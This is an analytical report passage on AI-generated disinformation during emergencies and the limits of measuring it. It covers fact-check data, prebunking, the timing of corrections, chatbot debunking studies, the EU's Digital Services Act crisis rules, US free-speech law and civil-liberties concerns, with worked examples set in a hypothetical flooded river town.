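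Think Digital Partners reports that the researchers reviewed existing studies, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and academia, and simulated a security incident. The 15 crises they studied include Southport and the Bondi shooting. The project also analysed the June 2025 conflict between Israel and Iran, according to *Meta Oversight Board* (Stockwell, 2025), a submission to the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions.

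Collecting crises in which AI played a role is a good way to learn what forms the threat takes. It can't show how often AI makes a crisis worse, because it leaves out the crises in which AI played no role.

| | Response went badly | Response held | Share that went badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI fakes circulated | 24 | 126 | 16% |
| No AI fakes | 6 | 44 | 12% |

Someone who studied only 15 of the 24 crises in the table's top-left cell would find AI-generated messages and a bad response every time. The full table shows a difference of four percentage points, which might exist only because larger crises attract more fakes and are harder to manage.

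Stockwell told Poland Insight that AI tools had produced only about 4–5% of the disinformation in the European elections, and that researchers had no evidence of AI directly influencing a result. AI has improved a great deal since those elections, so the share is probably higher now. A similar figure for emergencies would be useful, but is missing.

### How harmful 112 fact checks were

*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, October 2026) addresses harm more directly. Researchers from the University of Westminster and Full Fact examined 112 fact checks that Full Fact had published between January 2025 and March 2026 and that mentioned AI or were otherwise connected to it. Together, the false items had been seen tens of millions of times in Britain.

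The fact-checkers were sure that AI had made the fake in only 33 of 112 cases, and almost sure in another 13. In the other 66, they thought it likely or possible, or did not assess the question directly. The most common clue, found in 68 cases, was a glitch. For example, a picture of Iranian soldiers leading American servicemen away from a crashed bomber included a soldier with three hands. Audio was harder to judge, because a skilled impersonator can produce the same result as a voice generator. As glitches become rarer, fact-checkers may miss more of the best fakes.

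The researchers then judged whether each item could have real consequences. Their model requires the item to be false in a way that matters, on a subject that matters. Enough people must also believe it and have both the ability and the motivation to act.

| Result | Items |
|---|---|
| Only narrowly inaccurate | 17 |
| Subject of no consequence | 19 |
| Too few people believed it | 24 |
| Believers lacked the ability or motivation to act | 6 |
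| Substantial potential for harm | 46 |

Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues judged that 46 of the items (41%) had substantial potential for harm and 59% had little or none. This is more useful than a count of views, since it discards material that many people saw and few believed. But potential for harm is a judgement about what could happen or may have happened, so the 46 items had not necessarily hurt anybody.

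The sample isn't random either. Fact-checkers choose claims partly because they are spreading widely or might harm people, so the 41% is probably too high for AI-made falsehoods in general. On the other hand, Full Fact would rarely see the messages that would worry the river town most, a forged text sent to a few streets or a fake call to an emergency line.

The researchers sorted the possible harms into eight fields, including social unrest, abuse, fraud, health and trust in the police. None specifically covers how people respond to emergency warnings. Politics was the most common subject, appearing in 71 of the 112 items. Items that could affect emergencies may fall under unrest or health, but the report is mainly evidence about everyday AI disinformation.

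Full Fact's fact checks show that the flow of AI content is growing. Confirmed or suspected AI content accounted for 24% of them in the period, compared with 8% a year earlier. Part of the increase could come from fact-checkers looking harder for AI, but a threefold rise is hard to explain that way alone.

### What it would take to measure the harm

None of these cases includes a measurement of how many people failed to evacuate, shelter or seek rescue because of an AI-generated message. The absence of a figure is only weak evidence that the number is small, because hardly anyone has tried to measure it. The effect would also be easy to miss, since people who died can't report what they read and survivors may not know they were fooled.

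Suppose researchers survey households after a flood and compare places where fakes were common with similar places where they were rare. If shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the households evacuated, the number of households *n* they need in each group is roughly:

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

This gives the survey an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. In the table, 60% of households evacuated where fakes were rare.

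| Share that evacuated where fakes were common | Households needed in each group | Extra households left in danger, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 380 | 1,000 |
| 55% | About 1,530 | 500 |
| 58% | About 9,480 | 200 |

An ordinary survey could detect a large drop in the share of households that evacuate from a flood, but it would probably miss a drop of two percentage points, which could still leave 200 more households in every 10,000 in the path of the water. In a town with a few thousand homes, researchers couldn't reliably detect such a small drop even if every resident answered. They would have to combine results from many emergencies, including those where nothing went wrong.

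Researchers would also need to know who saw the fake posts. Residents remember this poorly, and platforms seldom share it. Platforms know roughly where their users are and when each post appeared on a screen, while emergency agencies have traffic counts, shelter registers and call logs. Researchers could combine these records without using names. They could start with hourly totals, for each neighbourhood, of how many times a fake post appeared on local screens and how many cars left.

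## Correcting false messages, and who may restrict them

The river town's officials have to act before anyone can measure the harm. They can answer false messages, before or after residents read them, or ask platforms to remove them. Answering is quicker and raises fewer legal problems, but it helps only people who see the answer before they act.

### Warning people about likely fakes

*Prebunking* means warning people about a false claim or a deceptive trick before they encounter it. Psychologists also call it inoculation, because some versions show people a weakened example of the trick. The Australian Institute for Disaster Resilience's *Emergency agency communicators are our bulwark against this current threat* argues that emergency agencies can easily make prebunking part of their normal communication. For example, the river town's county could use its flood leaflet to tell people to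 check any change of route they receive against the county's list of orders.

Teaching people to recognize manipulation has a real but small effect. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022), in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, ran short videos about manipulation techniques as advertisements on YouTube. In a one-question test within a day of seeing a video, viewers recognized a technique about five percentage points more often than people who had not seen one. Someone who recognizes emotional language in a test may still follow a forged evacuation order.

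The effects also fade. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. Written and video versions could still work after a month, while the effect of games faded faster. Reminders made the protection last longer. A leaflet sent in April may therefore do little in October. The county could send a reminder when forecasters first expect the river to rise, which is often a day or two before an evacuation.

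According to research reviewed in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), prebunking works only if someone guesses the trick in advance, and it often fails to carry over to other tricks. This is less of a problem in emergencies than in politics, because there are few useful lies to tell. Somebody will probably claim that the alert was a test, that the deadline has moved or that a different road is open. The county can teach people where to check such claims, even though it can't predict which road a false message will name.

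### Correcting in time

Once a false message is out, speed matters more than almost anything else about the correction. Suppose half of the people who will ever read the south-road text do so in the first 30 minutes, half of the rest in the next 30, and so on. Each reader acts 20 minutes after reading. If the county publishes a correction *t* minutes after the text, the share of readers who have not yet acted is:

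$$S(t)=2^{-(t-20)/30}\quad\text{for } t\ge 20$$

| Correction appears after | Readers who have not yet acted | Readers helped if half of these see it and two-thirds of those believe it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 100% | 33% |
| 30 minutes | 79% | 26% |
| 1 hour | 40% | 13% |
| 2 hours | 10% | 3% |
| 3 hours | 2% | Under 1% |

In an invented example, a correction sent after two hours would help only 10% of readers, even if everyone saw and believed it, while a mediocre one sent after half an hour would help 26%. The result would be similar for any false message that people read and act on quickly.

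Some of the best-studied methods are therefore too slow for the evening itself. Professional fact-checkers have to find a claim, trace its source and write up the result, which often takes hours or days. On X, users can propose a note under a misleading post, but the platform shows it only after raters who usually disagree find it helpful. That rule guards against partisan notes but delays their appearance. Both methods are more useful for a rumour that lasts weeks, such as the claim that survivors who apply for aid will lose their homes.

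An official rumour page lists false claims with the facts beside them. FEMA has run such pages after hurricanes. An official can add a line within minutes, and search engines and chatbots can find it. However, residents have to look for the page, and reading a false claim again can make it seem truer. Rani and colleagues cite experiments in which repetition had this effect even on people who knew the subject well. The page should therefore start with the correct instruction and mention the false one only once.

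The wording of a correction also matters, because people often keep reasoning from a false claim after someone has corrected it, which psychologists call the *continued influence effect*. A correction works better if it replaces the false explanation with a true one. If officials say only "The south-road text is fake," a resident won't know whether the north road has flooded. They could instead say, "The north road is open and deputies are directing traffic there. Someone forged the text about the south road."

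### Talking to a chatbot

AI may be able to answer individual doubts faster than officials can. Most research on this builds on *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), the study behind the DebunkBot chatbot. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it, and an LLM then responded to those reasons in a short conversation. Stockwell reports that about 2,000 people took part and that the conversations cut their confidence in the theory by 20%. The researchers still found a reduction two months later.

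Few methods of correction do as well, but the 20% reduction is relative, so someone who begins 80% sure of a theory ends up about 64% sure. A resident still 64% sure that the south road was the right route would probably drive south.

According to Rani and colleagues, follow-up research found that the effect disappeared when the chatbot tried to persuade people without giving counterevidence. Decades of evidence exist against old conspiracy theories, but in the first hour of a flood, nobody may have checked whether the levee has failed at the old mill, so a chatbot would have no counterevidence to give. It would do best against false claims that the county has already answered, because it could explain the answer to hundreds of people at once, in their own languages.

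Rani and colleagues then tested whether such conversations teach people to spot fakes on their own. Over a month, 67 participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or AI-generated. They discussed each one with a chatbot for up to nine rounds, then judged new items alone. Their accuracy rose by an average of 21% when the chatbot helped, but their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3% lower in week four than at the start, mostly because they got worse at recognizing fakes.

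The researchers suggest that people came to depend on the chatbot. With only 67 participants and a few new items per session, the size of the decline is uncertain. The design also favoured the chatbot, because the researchers removed the six of 55 news items that it misclassified. It was therefore almost never wrong about the items participants practised on. In an emergency, people would get worse advice and might have lost some of their ability to notice its errors.

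This hardly matters for one evening, when the resident needs to know which road to take more than she needs to learn to check messages herself, but it matters more between emergencies. A county that recommends a chatbot for checking messages should expect people to be less able to check them when the power or the phone network fails.

### Corrections that make people doubt the truth

Efforts to fight misinformation can also make people more suspicious of accurate information. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Hoes, Aitken and colleagues report three experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong that tested fact-checks, tips on spotting false news, and news coverage about misinformation. All three interventions made people less likely to believe false statements, and true ones too.

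Earlier research had already found a related problem with prebunking games. *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed earlier experiments and found that players had become more inclined to call any headline false, without getting better at telling true headlines from false ones. The games would look successful in an experiment that measured only belief in false headlines.

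Suppose a campaign lowers the share of households that would obey a forged order from 30% to 20%, and the share that would obey a genuine alert from 80% to 76%. In a flood with a forgery that reaches everyone, the campaign stops about 100 of every 1,000 households from obeying the forgery but leads 40 others to ignore the real alert. In a flood without a forgery, it still leads 40 to ignore the real alert and protects no one. The campaign therefore saves more households than it endangers only if more than 40% of floods come with a forgery, and the real figure today is surely far lower.

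These figures are illustrative, and the experiments concerned news, so nobody knows how much a campaign about forged alerts would reduce compliance with real ones. But counties should avoid general advice such as "don't believe everything you receive". Telling people how to recognize a genuine alert should do less harm, because it gives them reason to act as well as to doubt.

### Europe's crisis rules

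When corrections aren't enough, officials may want platforms to change what they show. The European Union has the most explicit law on this, the *Digital Services Act* (DSA; European Parliament and Council, 2022). Legislators added its crisis response mechanism, Article 36, late in the negotiations, after Russia invaded Ukraine. The mechanism applies only to very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. DSA Observatory's *The DSA's crisis approach* explains how it works.

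1. A board of national regulators recommends action, by a simple majority.
2. The European Commission, the EU's executive, may then adopt a decision that binds one or more platforms.
3. Each platform assesses whether its service contributes significantly to the threat, chooses measures to limit that contribution, and reports back.
4. The Commission monitors the measures. It can require a platform to review them and, if the board recommends it, to stop using them.

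The measures can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend them by up to three more. They might include changing how a feed ranks posts, adapting moderation or promoting trusted information. The platform chooses the specific measures, although the law lets the Commission press its views in a dialogue with the platform.

Article 36 defines a crisis as an exceptional event that seriously endangers people's safety or health across the EU or a large part of it. This could cover a war or a pandemic, and perhaps a flood across several countries. It would not cover a flood in one river town. Even if it did, a board of 27 regulators could not meet and vote before nine o'clock.

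Article 48 allows for voluntary crisis protocols. These are better suited to a local emergency because platforms and authorities agree the details in advance. Platforms might promise to display official information prominently, name an emergency contact and put more staff on urgent complaints. A very large platform that signs a protocol and then ignores it can face criticism from its auditors and, in some circumstances, a fine.

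The Commission does not seem to have used Article 36 so far. The Belgian legislator Vandenkendelaere (2023) pointed out in *Crisis response mechanism and so-called trusted flaggers* that the Commission could not use it over the conflict between Israel and Hamas because the board did not exist yet. The board has since started work. In January 2025, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, described the mechanism as available in special cases, according to MLex's *Platforms under DSA have to assess risks for electoral processes* (2025).

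Voluntary measures have also moved slowly. In November 2025, the Commission was still preparing a DSA protocol for incidents and crises, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The protocol should help EU and national authorities coordinate faster during serious incidents, such as election interference (Jahangir, 2025, *EU's Democracy Shield Prioritizes Coordination With Tech Firms Over Enforcement*). It is one of roughly 50 measures in a package called the Democracy Shield. Quaritsch (2025), in *The European Democracy Shield*, criticizes the gap between the package's ambitious rhetoric and its small-scale solutions, most of which are voluntary coordination and guidance.

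### What American law allows

American officials have less power over platforms. The First Amendment protects much false speech, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court declined to create a general exception for lies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also shields platforms from most liability for what their users post.

Forged warnings are easier to punish than most false claims. The leading opinion in *Alvarez* distinguished laws against impersonating government officers from laws that only restrict false speech, because the former also protect the government's own work. Someone who sends a text in the county's name could therefore face prosecution. A resident who mistakenly writes that the alert was probably only a test is giving an opinion, which the county has no power to suppress.

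Officials can still ask platforms to remove posts, but when a request becomes a threat has been disputed for years. In *Missouri v. Biden*, two states and several individuals argued that the federal government had pressured social media companies into suppressing posts, including some about COVID-19. The Supreme Court overturned an injunction in their favour in 2024 because they had not shown standing, the legal right to bring the claim. It did not decide whether the government had broken the law.

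The two sides settled the lawsuit on terms set out in the US District Court for the Western District of Louisiana's *Consent Decree*. A judge approved the decree on 25 March 2026, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). Oh and colleagues describe the outcome as a ruling that even indirect attempts to influence platforms are unconstitutional, but no court ruled on that.

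| Question | What the decree provides |
|---|---|
| Who has to comply? | The surgeon general, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) |
| What may they not do? | Threaten platforms with punishment to get protected speech removed or made less visible, or unilaterally direct or veto moderation decisions |
| Which platforms does it cover? | Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn and YouTube |
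| Whose posts does it protect? | Only those of the plaintiffs |
| What may the agencies still do? | Give platforms information to use as they wish, and say publicly that a post is wrong |
| How long does it last? | 10 years |
| Does the government admit wrongdoing? | No |

The decree does not bind FEMA, the states or any county. If a plaintiff accuses an agency of a violation, the agency has at least 15 business days to fix it before the plaintiff can go back to court, so the decree would hardly affect a three-hour response. The Brownstone Institute, which wanted more, called the government's concessions "decorative". The *Washington Post*'s editorial board praised the settlement as an example for future litigants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)*.

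The settlement may still make officials more cautious than its terms require. An emergency manager who has heard that a court banned contact with platforms might not report a forged alert to Facebook. The decree expressly allows even the three agencies to share such information, and the constitution does not stop a county from doing the same, as long as it makes no threats.

American law is stricter about AI voices in automated calls. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received calls that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in a primary election. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled the next month that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under a 1991 law, so callers usually need the recipient's consent. The law exempts calls for emergency purposes, so the county may use a synthetic voice to call people about the levee.

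The FCC fined the political consultant behind the New Hampshire calls $6 million, but about eight months after the calls. A fine may deter a consultant with a business to protect, but it won't do much to deter a foreign operator or an anonymous teenager. The ruling also doesn't cover the recording of the supposed fire chief if someone posts it in a group chat.

The federal government has closed several offices that tracked foreign disinformation. The State Department's Global Engagement Center shut in December 2024 after Congress let its authority lapse, and the department closed its successor in April 2025. In February 2025, the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Even before these closures, inspectors had found that divisions of the Department of Homeland Security monitored disinformation without coordinating with one another, as Oh and colleagues report.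 Intelligence officials weren't sure which division was in charge.

These offices would not have saved the river town, because they did not watch neighbourhood groups and could not have traced a text in three hours. They might have noticed that 20 towns had received similar texts in the same month, which no county can see from its own records.

### Three sets of proposals

Oh and colleagues propose federal action in the United States. CETaS, the security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, addresses Britain. The *World Disasters Report 2026*, from the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC), addresses governments everywhere.

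| Proposal | Main measures | Would it help before nine o'clock? |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | Signed official messages that platforms mark and move up feeds; yearly assessments of likely false claims; monitoring tools for local emergency managers | The monitoring tools might, but the priority in feeds needs a federal declaration first |
| CETaS | A national crisis plan for AI threats; warnings in chatbots; data-sharing with AI companies; action against advertising income | The chatbot warnings might, but one town's flood may never trigger a national plan |
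| IFRC | Disaster laws that deal with false information and protect rights; independent Red Cross and Red Crescent societies that can speak to the public | Yes, if the local branch has prepared |

The assessments that Oh and colleagues recommend would list the false claims most likely to disrupt the response to each kind of emergency, such as a false report of a dam failure during a flood. Each emergency plan would also name someone responsible for rapid corrections. This is probably the most useful of their ideas for a small county. It needs no new technology, and prebunking requires the same list.

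Their monitoring tools would look for sudden, coordinated bursts of posts instead of judging whether AI wrote each one, which is sensible because detectors perform badly on short texts. Stockwell describes a similar tool, SMART, which showed how quickly false claims spread after the Southport stabbings and where in Britain they were concentrated. Such a tool would help the county decide which rumour to answer first, but its users would need to remember that real residents also post in sudden bursts when a levee is failing.

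The CETaS plan would set thresholds for when an AI-related threat is serious enough for the government to step in, according to Think Digital Partners. *RESIST 3*, Pamment's handbook for British government communicators, already covers how to recognize and answer manipulated information. The thresholds would add criteria for when to act, and would need to be based on danger to people rather than the number of views.

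CETaS also wants chatbots to show a pop-up warning that their answers are unreliable while an incident is unfolding, The Independent reports. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk, for example, Grok named an uninvolved person as the confirmed killer. But most chatbot answers about the news are correct, so a blanket warning would also make people doubt many accurate answers, which is the side effect Hoes and colleagues found. Giving chatbots direct access to official alerts looks more promising, since it ended the false reassurance in Fadurudeen's tests. A pop-up could still be useful if it linked to the local emergency page.

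The remaining CETaS proposal is for Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, to examine the financial incentives for publishing AI-generated content. CETaS researchers found that Channel3Now, the site that spread a false name after the Southport attack, came from a service that advertises such content as a source of passive income. Cutting off advertising income would remove some publishers' only motive and would require no judgement about individual posts during an emergency, though it would not stop states or hoaxers.

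IFRC wants countries to treat reliable information as a core part of managing disasters, with procedures for verifying claims and communicating openly. It also wants any restriction on speech to be lawful, necessary and proportionate. In an appeal adopted in 2024, the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement asks states to "prevent, stop and remedy" misinformation that harms, among other things, the reputations of its staff and volunteers. This request is in tension with IFRC's position, because a government that disliked criticism of its relief effort could quote it to justify silencing the critics.

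### When the government is wrong

Civil-liberties groups object to emergency powers over speech partly because the authorities are sometimes wrong themselves. The state sent the false missile alert in Hawaii. In western Altadena, evacuation orders came hours after the fire had started. A rule that official messages override all others would have made the false alert harder to correct, and made it riskier for neighbours in Altadena to tell each other to leave before the orders came.

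Governments also deceive on purpose. IFRC writes that authorities in some places have withheld critical information or published misleading accounts during emergencies, and that some have used laws against disinformation to detain journalists. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor, for spreading rumours after he warned colleagues about a new illness. He later died of the illness, which was COVID-19. If the levee board in the river town had the power to remove "false" claims, it could use that power against the engineer who photographed water seeping through the levee.

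Restricting messages can also make a true official warning harder to confirm. When people in Connecticut changed the channel in 2005 and found ordinary programmes, they had reason to doubt the evacuation order, because any station was free to report an evacuation. If residents know that officials can remove messages that contradict them, they cannot take the absence of contradiction as confirmation.

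Blocking communication altogether is worse, because people who can't get online can't read a correction or ask for rescue. Journalists and activists cited by the campaign group Access Now in the IFRC report said that internet shutdowns and false information together delayed help and increased the number of deaths after the 2023 floods in north-eastern Libya. They give no estimate of how many deaths this caused, and floodwater had also damaged the networks.

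Emergency powers may also outlast the emergency. In March 2020, Hungary made it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to spread falsehoods that obstruct the response to an emergency. The law that gave the government its special pandemic powers ended that June, but the change to the criminal code remained in force. When the EU was drafting Article 36, 38 civil society organizations warned that the Commission could declare a crisis on its own and keep measures in place for years.

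Legislators answered some of these objections by requiring the Commission to have the board's recommendation and by putting a time limit on the measures. DSA Observatory argues that the definition of a crisis is still vague enough to cover threats that have not yet materialized, and that the law does not settle who decides which information counts as reliable.

Time limits, or *sunset clauses*, work only if whoever holds the power does not control the event that ends it. Oh and colleagues would end the priority for official messages when the emergency declaration ends. But presidents can renew emergencies declared under the National Emergencies Act, one of the laws the proposal relies on, and they have renewed the one over Iran every year since 1979. Tying the priority to the alert itself would be safer. American alerts already carry an expiry time, so the county's order could lose its place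 at the top of the feed at that time unless the county issues a new one.

Oh and colleagues answer the free-speech objection mainly by proposing to amplify official messages and remove nothing. This is much better than deletion, because the engineer's photograph stays online and residents can compare it with the county's statement. But moving one message up moves others down, and a government could use that to bury criticism, much as the Chinese government uses bursts of posts to distract people. Official messages should therefore get priority only when they give instructions about immediate danger, never when they describe how well the authorities are doing.

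Amplification also raises the question of whether a government may compel platforms to carry its messages. Oh and colleagues describe their proposals as voluntary, yet they also want Congress to make participation mandatory because platforms might refuse. They consider such a mandate content-neutral, meaning it would not favour any particular message, but this is doubtful because its purpose is to favour the government's messages. DSA Observatory points out that the Council of Europe, a human rights organization, advises states not to oblige platforms to carry specific pieces of content. However, American broadcasters already have to carry national emergency alerts from the president, and few people regard that as censorship.

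Where removal is necessary, platforms can limit it to forged warnings. To remove the south-road text, a platform needs to know only whether the county sent it. It doesn't have to decide whether the south road is safe or trust the county's opinion about the flood. A dishonest official could still disown a genuine but embarrassing message, so the county should have to cite its public list of messages as evidence, and outsiders should keep copies of that list.

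Residents also need a source of information other than the government. In polling for Full Fact that PoliticsHome cites, 17% of people in Britain chose none of the listed institutions, which included the police, local authorities and the media, when asked which they would trust most in a major national emergency. IFRC argues that national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies should be free to act independently even though they work alongside the state. If the county wrongly announced that the levee was safe, a local branch with that freedom could tell people to leave anyway.
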